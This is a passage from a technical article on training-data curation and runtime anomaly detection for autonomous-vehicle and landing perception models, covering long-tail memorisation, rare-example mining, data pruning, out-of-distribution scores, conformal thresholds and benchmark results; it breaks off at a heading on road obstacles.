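Here n is the number of samples, α is the frequency of a subpopulation and E is an average over the possible frequencies. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once. Feldman's example has 50,000 samples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the samples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is 0.47/50,000. With ten classes, the best possible error rate is roughly 15%, and a model that did not memorise these samples would have an error rate about seven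 percentage points higher.

The argument extends to some mislabelled samples. If an isolated sample's label is more likely to be right than wrong, the model should learn it, even though a few such labels will be errors. But if many similar samples have a different label, the model can learn the right answer from them, and memorising the exception may do harm. Engineers can therefore be more confident about correcting an error in a crowded part of the dataset than in a sparse one. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

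Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the effect in real images. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and compared how often models classified an image correctly with and without it in their training data. For about 32% of the images, the difference was at least 30 percentage points. Although some of these images were mislabelled, removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The models' accuracy on each of 1,298 test images depended strongly on a single memorised training image.

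*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Waymo, provides the most direct evidence for driving. It distinguishes rare objects from hard ones. A distant car with only a handful of lidar points is hard to detect, and adding more such examples to the training data will not supply the missing information. An oddly shaped truck nearby is rare, but the detector may recognise it easily after training on enough examples.

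One method finds rare objects by taking the feature vector of each object that a lidar detector finds and estimating how common similar vectors are. It makes this estimate with a normalizing flow, a network that learns a probability distribution, and treats objects in low-density regions as rare. The objects it ranked as rarest in Waymo's public dataset included oversized trucks, flatbed trailers and a motorcycle under a trailer, but also some incorrect bounding boxes.

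To test the benefit, the team trained a detector on a fully labelled tenth of the data. They then selected 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those remaining, for people to label, and had software label the rest. They used vehicles longer than seven metres as a stand-in for rare objects.

| How the team chose tracks | Share that were large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement between five detectors | 13.7% |
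| Disagreement, without distant or sparse objects | 24.6% |
| Low density | 30.6% |
| Low density, without distant or sparse objects | 31.9% |

Average precision on large vehicles rose by about 31%, from 43.6 to roughly 57. A detector trained entirely on human labels scored 60.2, and doubling the selection to 6% matched that score. Choosing the tracks with the first detector's worst errors did not help, because many of those tracks were simply hard to see. Length is a crude measure of rarity, and the test did not cover unusual pedestrians.

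### What happens to rare groups when engineers prune data?

Recent studies of data pruning, which removes samples to reduce the computation needed for training, show that a method can fail despite good average accuracy. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) found that one method with excellent average accuracy on CIFAR-100 had deleted entire classes when it reduced the dataset to a tenth of its size.

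*RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) compared methods on iNaturalist, a collection of more than 600,000 wildlife photographs in 13 groups that range from 381 to 196,613 images. Without pruning, the average accuracy across the groups was 83.6% and the accuracy of the worst group was 69.7%.

| Method | Average, half removed | Worst group, half removed | Average, 90% removed | Worst group, 90% removed |
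|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDDS | 80.3% | 49.3% | 63.2% | 0.0% |
| InfoBatch | 81.7% | 62.8% | 70.7% | 5.5% |
| MetriQ | 84.2% | 66.0% | 78.3% | 65.1% |
| RCAP | 84.3% | 66.4% | 83.0% | 68.5% |

TDDS and InfoBatch select individual samples without regard to their group. MetriQ and RCAP first decide how many samples to keep from each group, which protects small groups. RCAP also caps the loss it uses for selection so that probable label errors do not displace other samples.

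These methods remove far more than the 2% removed in the wheelchair example, and they do so to save computation, so the size of the effect may differ in that example, but the same remedy would probably work. If the engineer had limited deletions to 2% of each group, the screen could have removed at most six wheelchair users instead of 150. But this works only if the dataset records which images show wheelchair users.

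### Sorting flagged samples by cause

A score cannot show why a sample is an outlier, so a person has to establish the cause before anyone deletes the sample. D'souza and colleagues point out that mislabelled samples need cleaning or relabelling, while atypical ones may need more data or more weight in training. For a safety-related component, developers can also reserve the sample for testing or narrow the operational design domain (ODD).

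| Decision | When to choose it | Example | Reason to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right label is clear | A cyclist labelled "pedestrian" | The old and new labels, and the rule that decides between them |
| Delete | The data are unusable, the right label is unknowable, or the scene is outside the ODD | A file with half of the image missing | The defect, and why nobody could repair it |
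| Keep and collect more | The label is right and the scene is inside the ODD, but there are few like it | A wheelchair user crossing a road | The number available and the number needed |
| Reserve for testing | The case would show whether the model copes with unfamiliar examples | Wheelchair users filmed in a different city | The safety claim that the case will test |
| Narrow the ODD | The team cannot collect enough data or make the model reliable | Roads in heavy snow | The new limit, and how the car will stay within it |

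A blurred or muddy image does not belong in the second row if the camera will sometimes produce such images in service and people can still label them. A developer also cannot remove wheelchair users from the ODD of a city robotaxi, because the developer does not control who crosses the road. The developer would have to exclude certain streets or reduce the car's speed instead.

Applied this way, the "relevant" criterion conflicts with the long-tail argument only if engineers treat an image's distance from the other samples as proof that it is outside the ODD. A Chinese traffic sign is irrelevant to a car approved only for Europe, but a wheelchair user in a European city is relevant, however rare in the dataset. The "complete" criterion requires such images because the data must cover the whole ODD.

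Some corrections require changing the labelling rules. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 document images, found frequent errors that arose because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. A model trained on those labels learned the mistakes and predicted them with high confidence. Similarly, if the instructions don't state whether a wheelchair user counts as a pedestrian, annotators may consistently choose the wrong class.

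Written reasons also let an auditor count the decisions for each group. The auditor could then notice that half of all examples showing wheelchair users had been marked "unusable", a pattern they might miss across 2,000 separate deletions with no recorded reasons.

### Why the test set needs its hard cases

Engineers should correct wrong labels in test data but should not delete images just because they are hard for the model to classify. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether each of 10,000 correctly labelled test images contains a pedestrian. It misclassifies 115 of them, including 15 of the 30 that show wheelchair users, so its error rate is 1.15%.

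If the engineer deletes the 200 images with the highest loss, the error rate falls to zero. With two classes, the model is wrong exactly when it gives the true label a probability below 0.5, so the 115 errors have the 115 highest losses. But the model has not changed, so it will still fail to recognise about half of the wheelchair users on the road.

Even the full test set gives only a rough estimate of the error rate for that group. With 15 errors in 30 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 69%. A useful estimate requires a larger, separate set of images of wheelchair users, with its own reported result. The team can also report separately on any images too ambiguous for people to label, since the car will still have to respond safely to such scenes.

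Developers can also weaken a test by repeatedly adjusting the model to pass it. The Safety Critical Systems Club therefore distinguishes test data, which the development team uses, from verification data, which people independent of that team may use for assurance. Some of the reserved rare cases belong in the verification data.

### Can generated anomalies fill the gaps?

Generative models can produce scenes that are too rare or dangerous to film. These scenes can add examples of a known class, such as wheelchair users at night labeled "pedestrian", or provide unknown objects to train an anomaly detector.

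Hodge and colleagues describe three methods of the second kind. One creates examples at the edge of the normal data by training a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Dream-Box adds unfamiliar objects to pictures using a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step. People can inspect the results to better understand where the detector fails. FodFoM uses several large pretrained models to describe the training images and generate others that are similar in meaning but different. It also blurs the main object in real images so that only the background remains clear.

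A detector can learn to recognise such images without learning to recognise real anomalies. It might react to traces left by the image generator, or to the blur. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, for example, training on noise did not help with photographs of unfamiliar classes. Artificial label errors are also an imperfect substitute for real ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that most detectors coped better with real annotators' mistakes than with the same number of random ones.

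Generated samples at the edge of the normal data carry a further risk, because rare but valid cases also lie there. If a generator produces something like a wheelchair user and the image is labelled as an anomaly, the detector may learn to reject real wheelchair users. A developer can check whether the generated images help or harm by training two detectors, only one of which sees them, on otherwise identical data. Both should then be tested on real anomalies that neither has seen, to measure any improvement, and on real wheelchair users, to measure any increase in false alarms.

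## How can a running system recognise an anomalous input?

Even a carefully prepared dataset will lack some of the things a car meets on the road. A monitor has to recognise them while the car is moving, without access to the correct output. It can examine the sensor data before the model runs, the model's internal activations, the model's output, or other evidence about the same scene.

### Checks before the model runs

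The simplest monitor compares measurements from other sensors with written limits. For the runway detector of Dario and colleagues, satellite positioning and an inertial sensor would supply the aircraft's position and attitude. If the aircraft rolls by 14° and the limit is 10°, the monitor rejects the image, whatever it shows. Engineers can verify this rule as they would any short piece of software, but it covers only quantities that a sensor measures.

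Statistics of the image itself can reveal fog, glare or a faulty camera. Dario and colleagues' monitor compares the brightness, colour saturation, edge detail and entropy of each new image with the extremes of the training images. Entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness level i. An image that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8 bits. If thick fog leaves only four equally common levels, the entropy drops to 2 bits.

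The monitor rejects an image if any of the four properties is out of range, so each check adds to the false alarms. If the checks were independent and each rejected 1% of normal images, together they would reject 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴). Ferreira and colleagues consider such methods good at finding sensor defects and changes of light or weather but poor at finding new classes of object. A new object, such as a dog on the road, may be missed because it hardly changes the brightness of the whole image.

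An autoencoder can respond to content as well. This is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from the code. Engineers train it on normal images only, in the hope that it will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The detector score is the average squared difference between the n original pixel values xᵢ and the rebuilt values x̂ᵢ:

s(x) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

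Averaging the error over the whole image makes small objects hard to detect. Suppose the error is normally 0.010 and an obstacle that fills 0.1% of the image has an error of 0.5. The average rises only to about 0.0105, which may be within the normal variation between images. Some monitors avoid this problem by checking for outliers among the codes instead.

All of these checks can run before the perception model, or without it. Ferreira and colleagues point out that this independence simplifies the engineering but makes it harder to predict the model's mistakes. Even an autoencoder trained on the same images as the perception model may learn different features, and so reject images that the model would handle correctly.

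### Distances and boxes inside the model

The perception model's own feature vectors show how it has processed an input. A monitor can compare the vector z of a new image with the vectors of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance does this with an average vector μ_c for each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how the features normally vary together:

s(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

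If the features are uncorrelated, this means dividing each feature's deviation from the class average by its usual spread, squaring the results and adding them up. A deviation of 2 therefore adds 16 to the total if the feature's usual spread is 0.5, but only 0.25 if it is 4. The minimum selects the nearest class.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computed this score at several layers of a network and combined the results. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the score often depends strongly on the length of the feature vector, so anomalies with short vectors could be mistaken for normal inputs. Scaling every vector to the same length made many of these anomalies detectable.

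The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms one bell-shaped cloud of the same shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids this assumption by scaling all vectors to length one and measuring the distance to the k-th nearest training vector z₍ₖ₎:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Engineers can use the same distance to screen a dataset, but a running monitor has to find the neighbours quickly. According to the paper, approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of images. The car also has to store the vectors, and a million vectors of 512 numbers take up about 2 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

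A box monitor, introduced by Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling in *Outside the Box* (2019), needs much less memory. They ran the training images through a trained network and recorded the neuron values in a chosen layer for each image it classified correctly. They then grouped each class's values into clusters and stored the lowest and highest value of every neuron in each cluster, which together define a box. For a new image, the monitor accepts the predicted class only if all the layer's neuron values lie inside one of that class's boxes.

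In a two-neuron example from Henzinger and colleagues, the box for one class ran from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. An image assigned to that class with values of 0.03 and 0.35 would pass, but one with values of 0.20 and 0.35 would fail because 0.20 is outside the first range. The check takes at most two comparisons per neuron for each box. But a box also covers combinations of values that never occurred in training, so a novel object can produce one of these combinations and pass. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another detector in parallel for such cases. Enlarging the boxes can reduce false alarms, but it also adds more combinations that never occurred in training.

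### Confidence and energy at the output

The oldest of the common output scores uses the softmax confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) found that the largest class probability tends to be lower for wrong and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs than for correctly classified ones. If f_k is the model's score for class k, the detector score is

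s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k, where p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

This needs almost no extra computation. But softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores, so it discards their overall level. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), keeps that level:

E(x) = −T ln Σ_k exp(f_k / T)

T is a constant, usually 1. Higher energy means a more anomalous input, because training tends to lower the energy of inputs like the training images. One classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was almost equally confident about a normal photograph (1.0) and a house number (0.99), although it had no class for house numbers. The energy was −11.19 for the photograph and −7.11 for the house number.

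Liu and colleagues explain the difference with a short derivation. For T = 1, the logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest class score:

ln(max_k p_k) = E(x) + max_k f_k

Normal inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher maximum score. Adding the two values partly cancels these differences, which removes information that could have identified an anomaly.

An invented example shows how the anomaly scores can disagree. A classifier with the classes car, truck and bus gives an ordinary car class scores of 10, 4 and 2. It gives a horse-drawn carriage, which belongs to none of these classes, scores of 5, −1 and −3. The monitor also uses two uncorrelated features, which average 4 and 2 for cars and usually vary by 1 and 0.5. Their values are 4.5 and 2.25 for the ordinary car, and 5.5 and 2.5 for the carriage. Both inputs are nearest to the car class. Each threshold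 lets 95% of normal inputs pass.

| Score | Ordinary car | Carriage | Reject if | Decision on the carriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 99.7% | 99.7% | Below 90% | Accept |
| Energy | −10.0 | −5.0 | Above −7 | Reject |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.5 | 3.25 | Above 6 | Accept |

All three of the carriage's class scores are five lower than the car's, so softmax gives both objects the same probabilities, but the carriage's energy is five higher. The carriage's distance is (1.5/1)² + (0.5/0.5)² = 3.25, which is within the usual range for cars. Another object might have the same class scores as the ordinary car but features of 4 and 4. Its distance would be 16, and only the distance score would reject it.

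Which score works best therefore depends on the anomaly, which engineers do not know in advance. Li, Lu and colleagues go further and argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that neither an uncertain output nor an unusual feature vector directly shows that an input comes from a different distribution.

A monitor can also use all the class probabilities instead of only the largest. Diers and Pigorsch, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2022), fitted an isolation forest to the softmax outputs for held-out normal images, which requires no change to the classifier. Suppose one image receives probabilities of 60% "car", 40% "truck" and 0% "bus", and another receives 60%, 20% and 20%. The largest probability is the same for both, but if normal images, such as those of vans, often produce the first pattern and rarely the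 second, the forest can separate them.

### Asking several models

An ensemble is a group of models that perform the same task. If engineers train them separately, the models should agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. A common measure subtracts the average entropy of the M individual predictions from the entropy of their average p̄:

s(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

Suppose two models each give a vehicle a 50% chance of being a car and a 50% chance of being a truck. Both predictions and their average have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. The vehicle may look like both. If one model is 99% sure of "car" and the other is 99% sure of "truck", the average is still 50:50, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits.

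Five models need roughly five times the computation of one. Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, so their outputs can agree and still be wrong. Monte Carlo dropout is an alternative that needs only one trained network. It switches off a random selection of neurons, runs the network, and repeats this with other selections to see how much the output changes. It still has to process every image several times, which Ferreira and colleagues identify as a difficulty for systems that must react in real time.

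### Evidence from time and other sensors

A monitor can count how often a detection appears and disappears, because real objects do not do so several times a second. If a detector running at ten frames a second reports an object in the first frame, misses it in the second and reports it again in the third, the detection has changed twice. A rule that allowed only one change would raise an alarm at the third frame, 0.2 seconds after the first detection. The same rule applied to labels could have flagged the detection of Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's software reclassified several times before the crash. The rule cannot catch an object that the detector never reports, because there are no changes to count.

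Engineers can write such rules by hand or learn them from data. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that learns how labels normally change between frames and how large boxes usually are at each position in the image. A pedestrian box near the horizon would be suspicious if it were as tall as the box for someone ten metres away.

Another sensor can provide evidence even about a single frame. If two sensors measure the distance to the same object as d₁ and d₂, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the monitor can compute

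r = |d₁ − d₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

A system can compare two sensors by dividing the difference between their measurements by the combined typical error. Suppose a camera estimates a distance of 40 metres with a typical error of 3 metres, and lidar measures 31 metres with a typical error of 0.1 metres. The difference is 9 metres and the combined error is about 3 metres, so the result is 3.0. If the errors follow a bell curve, a difference at least this large occurs by chance in only about 0.3% of cases. The check does not show which sensor is wrong, and it fails if fog affects both in the same way.

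A second camera can help find missed objects. If a detector finds a pedestrian in one camera's image but not in the other's, it has probably missed the pedestrian in one or reported a false one in the other. Ferreira and colleagues consider comparisons between sensors very effective for geometric tasks, but not for purely semantic ones. For example, lidar can confirm that something stands 31 metres ahead, but not that it is a police officer if it only measures distance.

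### Training with known anomalies

The scores described so far need only normal data. In outlier exposure, engineers also train the model on a collection of known anomalies and teach it to be unsure about them. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) adds a second term to the usual training loss. For a classifier with K classes, the total is

L = −ln p_y(x) + λ · [−(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k(x′)]

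Here x is a normal image with label y, x′ is a known anomaly, and λ sets how much the anomalies count. The part in square brackets is smallest when all classes receive the same probability. With three classes, it is 2.03 if the model gives an anomaly probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and 1.10 if the split is even. Training therefore pushes the model towards an even split on anomalies, which makes low softmax confidence a better sign of an anomalous input.

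Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to energy. They penalise normal images whose energy is above one limit and anomalies whose energy is below another. If the limits are −20 and −5, a normal image with an energy of −18 receives a penalty of (−18 + 20)² = 4, and an anomaly with an energy of −9 receives a penalty of (−5 + 9)² = 16. In their CIFAR-10 tests, with 95% of normal images accepted, the share of anomalies that passed the monitor fell from 33% to 3.3% on average after this training.

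The value of the method depends on whether what a system learns from some anomalies helps it recognise others. The 2018 paper found that it did. Diers and Pigorsch also reported good results when they trained a separate classifier to distinguish the softmax outputs for normal images from those for photographs of food, then tested it on other kinds of image. Li and colleagues found improvements on most tests with new classes but none on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs.

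They also tried adding an explicit "anything else" class. They trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The classifier put bottles and cans into that class but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A car maker that used fallen tyres and ladders as examples of this class might similarly detect a dropped bucket but not a deer.

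Outlier exposure can also make the perception model less accurate. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it reduced accuracy by over 10% on images whose appearance had changed but whose correct label had not. Such a model might become less reliable in fog because it was trained to give low confidence on anything unusual. Li and colleagues also saw a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary images, but Liu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed similar after energy training. A separate monitor avoids the problem because engineers can train it on anomalies without changing the perception model.

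### Finding unknown obstacles pixel by pixel

A car's monitor must locate an anomaly as well as detect it. A crate that measures 30 by 40 pixels covers only 0.06% of a camera image with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so it may hardly change a single score for the whole image. A semantic segmentation network gives every pixel a score for each class, such as "road", "car" or "building". The monitor can use these class scores to compute a softmax or energy score for each pixel, which gives a map of how anomalous each part of the image seems. This adds little computation, because the network has already produced the class scores.

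To find obstacles in the map, the monitor can then keep the high-scoring pixels on or beside the road and join neighbouring ones into regions. Pixels on the border between a car and the road also tend to score highly, since either class could be correct. The monitor can remove the thin lines they form by discarding narrow regions, but this can also remove distant obstacles. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a crate half a metre wide spans 40 pixels at 25 metres but only 10 at 100 metres.

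Engineers can adapt outlier exposure to this task by pasting animals, furniture and other objects into road images and training the network to give low-confidence predictions for those pixels. As with other generated anomalies, the network may learn to recognise the pasted edges instead of unfamiliar objects, so the test images need to show real obstacles.

An object detector can leave an unknown object unreported, but a segmentation network must label every pixel and may confidently label the object "road". Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that can catch this error by checking whether the segmentation map agrees with the geometry of the lidar points. If several points lie 40 centimetres above the surface in an area labelled "road", the label is probably wrong, even if the network's confidence is high.

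### Setting the threshold

To use an anomaly score as a monitor, engineers must choose a threshold at which the system rejects an input. They usually choose it using only normal data, because they cannot collect a representative sample of all anomalies. They score normal inputs that neither the model nor the detector was trained on, then set the threshold so that a chosen share of these inputs passes. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 95%, the threshold lies between the 950th and 951st scores, ranked from least to most anomalous.

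Conformal p-values turn this procedure into a guarantee. Engineers set aside n normal inputs, called the calibration set, and compute a detector score sᵢ for each. If higher scores mean more anomalous, the p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 999 calibration scores and four are at least as high as the new input's score. The p-value is then (1 + 4)/1000 = 0.005. A monitor that rejects every input with a p-value of 0.005 or less will reject at most 0.5% of normal inputs on average.

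If the new input is normal, it is one more sample of the same kind as the calibration inputs, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It has a probability of 5 in 1,000 of being among the top five. This argument does not depend on how the detector works or on the shape of the score distribution. According to *ConfHit* (2026), it requires that the score be trained independently of the calibration data and the new input, and that the calibration inputs and the new one be exchangeable. Inputs are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability, as with independent samples from one distribution.

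Driving data can easily violate the second condition. Successive frames are nearly identical, so 999 frames from one trip contain much less information than 999 frames from different trips. A calibration set recorded in summer is not exchangeable with data from winter driving, so the false-alarm rate may rise far above 0.5% when the first snow falls.

The guarantee also does not cover how many anomalies the detector catches. A detector that gave every input a random score would have valid p-values, but it would reject only about 0.5% of anomalies, the same share as for normal inputs. The detection rate depends on how well the score separates anomalies from normal inputs, and engineers can measure that rate only for the anomalies they have.

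Bates, Candès and colleagues point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that the 0.5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. A car maker has only one set, and for independent samples and continuous scores, about one in 20 sets of 999 examples would give a true false-alarm rate above 0.9%. Bates and colleagues developed adjusted p-values whose false-alarm guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. These are more cautious, so they can detect fewer anomalies.

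They also show that combining p-values can cause too many false alarms. Fisher's method, a standard statistical test, pools many p-values to decide whether a batch contains any anomaly. It assumes that the p-values are independent, but they all depend on the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input will seem more anomalous. For large batches with three times as many inputs as the calibration set, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would do so 20.5% of the time. A monitor that pools evidence from many frames needs to correct for this dependence.

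The size of the calibration set also limits how rare false alarms can be. With 999 scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so at ten frames a second even the strictest threshold would allow one false alarm every 100 seconds on average. To guarantee no more than one an hour, or one in 36,000 frames, engineers would need at least 35,999 calibration scores from exchangeable inputs.

### Can a language model describe what is odd?

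One kind of vision-language model converts both images and text into vectors and learns to give an image and its caption similar ones. A monitor can use such a model to compare the camera image with descriptions such as "a clear road" and "an animal on the road". It can compute the text vectors in advance, so each new image needs only one pass through the image network. Zimmermann and colleagues mention an earlier monitor of this type, DECIDER, which compares images with written attributes of each class to make a second prediction, and trains a classifier to predict when the main model will fail. Such monitors need suitable descriptions, written by a person or another model.

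The other kind of model generates its own text. When prompted to describe what is unusual in a scene, it might output that a truck is lying on its side across two lanes. Such descriptions can reveal odd combinations of familiar things, which caused many of the failures behind the robotaxi recalls. They also give the planning software or a remote worker more information to act on than a single number does.

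However, a model writing 400 characters a second would take 4.4 seconds to produce a 1,770-character answer, the average length for Shin's open question. A car at 100 km/h travels about 120 metres in that time. Narrower questions get faster answers, but Shin found that they also made models leave out dangerous findings. A slow model is therefore better suited to noticing a closed road or a flooded street well ahead than to triggering emergency braking.

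A model can also describe a scene fluently without using the image. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered questions about the movement of nearby objects equally well when the picture was black. Engineers can run the same test on a monitor by giving it blank images and images from other trips. If it still describes a plausible road scene, its descriptions of real scenes deserve little trust.

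### Predicting missed people

In March 2026, Zimmermann and colleagues presented a monitor for a failure that most of the other methods do not address directly, a detector overlooking a person. It compares two views of the same image. One consists of the internal features of YOLOv8, the detector it monitors. The other comes from DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels. Two small networks convert these into lists of 64 numbers, e₁ and e₂, and the monitor computes the cosine of the angle between them:

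s(x) = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

A cosine near 1 means that the two views agree. The team trained the monitor on COCO photographs, labelling an image "safe" if YOLOv8 had found every person in it and "unsafe" if it had missed any. The monitor accepts an image only if the cosine is above 0.843. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost always have a cosine near zero, so the monitor should reject meaningless inputs.

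For each monitor, the table shows the share of people in the accepted images that YOLOv8 found. The team set the thresholds to reject 5% of safe COCO images and used the same thresholds for the other images.

| Images | No monitor | Nearest neighbours | The new monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3% | 65.1% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 32.7% | 29.5% |
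| Average of six unusual image types | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

The figures improve because the monitor rejects images in which YOLOv8 has missed people, not because YOLOv8 finds more of them. The car would still need a safe response to each rejection. The gain is large for ordinary photographs, where the missed people are mostly not anomalous in any general sense and the nearest-neighbour distance is of little use. It is much smaller in bad weather. The paper's conclusion also gives about 85% for unfamiliar types of image, but its detailed results give an average of 34.2%.

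The comparison with nearest neighbours also favours the new monitor, because only it was trained on examples of missed people. A version that replaced the angle with an ordinary small network trained on the same labels reached 83.7%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from these labels and combining the two sets of features, not from the angle. Replacing DINO with CLIP, a vision-language model about five times as large, gave 84.5%, compared with 85.1% for DINO in the same test. The team suggests that training on captions makes CLIP less sensitive to details such as a partly hidden body.

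Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the monitor's speed, but they say running DINO as well as YOLOv8 adds significant overhead, and they suggest checking only some frames. If the monitor checked every fifth frame at ten frames a second, a problem could appear up to 0.4 seconds before the next check. A car at 100 km/h travels about 11 metres in that time.

### Checking a landing model's internal features

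*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attempt to show which feature of an image is missing, which distances and angles do not reveal. The model locates the four corners of a runway, and other software uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. An error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

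The model divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. Single numbers in such a list rarely have a clear meaning, so the team searched for 512 recurring patterns, which they call atoms, and approximated each patch as a combination of no more than eight:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

Each d is an atom, and each x is the strength of the corresponding atom, which is zero for most atoms. To find out which atoms relate to the runway, Valentin and colleagues compared images from two simulators and two satellite-image sources. They classified atoms that appeared about equally often in all four sources as content, and the rest as style. The content atoms they inspected responded to features such as runway markings and edges, while the style atoms responded to textures or rendering artefacts. Content atoms accounted for about 82% of the model's reliance, measured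 from its output weights and the atoms' typical strength.

The monitor then checks which atoms are present in a summary of the new image and calculates the probability that the model has enough to work with:

p = σ(b + Σ β_j a_j)

Here a_j is 1 if atom j is present and 0 if not, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The team required b to be zero or negative and every weight β_j to be zero or positive. An image with none of the relevant atoms therefore gets a low probability, and each atom found can raise it but not lower it. If b is −3 and three atoms have weights of 2, 1.5 and 1, the probability is 82% when all three are present but only 27% when just the first is. An engineer can see which atoms were absent from a rejected image.

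The monitor needed only 34 of the 512 atoms to reach an AUROC of 0.96, and 78% of those 34 were content atoms. Valentin and colleagues give no figure for its speed. The final sum is easy to compute, but the aircraft would also have to break each image summary down into atoms.

The test was easier than the task a landing system would face. The anomalies were crops of the same images with all four runway corners outside the frame, so the monitor mainly had to detect whether a runway was present. The landing model's median error on test images was 1.9 pixels, but a few much larger errors raised the mean to 4.4. The team links these larger errors to runways that were hidden or only partly out of frame, but did not test whether the monitor would reject those images. The team also warns that if all four image sources share an incidental feature, such as clear skies, the method could wrongly treat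 it as content.

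## How well do anomaly detectors work?

Published results for these detectors range from almost perfect to no better than guessing. Much of the spread comes from the tests, which differ in how strange the anomalies are, how large they appear in the image and what counts as a success.

### Near and far anomalies in image classification

By 2023, researchers had published more than 100 papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in about six years, but their test set-ups varied too much to tell which methods worked. To address this, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) provided six common benchmarks for image classifiers and results for 40 methods. The accompanying paper by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), *OpenOOD v1.5*, added tests on ImageNet and "full-spectrum" tests. In a full-spectrum test, some of the normal images have been changed in ways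 that don't affect their label, such as a brightened photo of a cat, and a detector loses points for rejecting them.

These benchmarks separate near anomalies, which resemble the normal classes, from far ones, which do not. For a dog-breed classifier, a wolf would be a near anomaly and a brick wall a far one. Newer work keeps the distinction, and *RankOOD* (2026) compares its method with 35 others on both kinds.

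Li and colleagues measured the gap on classifiers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The near anomalies were photographs of other classes from the larger ImageNet collection, and the far ones were close-ups of textures. Each threshold let 95% of normal images pass, and the table shows the share of anomalies that also passed. The "top score" columns use the largest class score before softmax.

| Classifier | Near, softmax | Near, top score | Far, softmax | Far, top score |
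|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 85% | 71% | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 71% | 55% | 47% |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 69% | 69% | 54% | 44% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G) | 56% | 45% | 48% | 34% |

Larger models with broader training did much better, but even the best missed about a third of the textures. Softmax confidence missed 66.5% of anomalies on average across 14 models and three sets of anomalies.

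Some of the improvement may come from contaminated tests. Li and colleagues found that AUROC jumped suddenly for models that had trained on the larger ImageNet collection before learning the 1,000 classes. The near anomalies come from that same collection, so these models had already seen such images. Test sets can also contain images of normal classes that are wrongly labelled as anomalous. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found that in some popular test sets more than half of the "anomalous" images contained an object from a known class, so detectors were penalised for correctly accepting them.

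### Obstacles on the road

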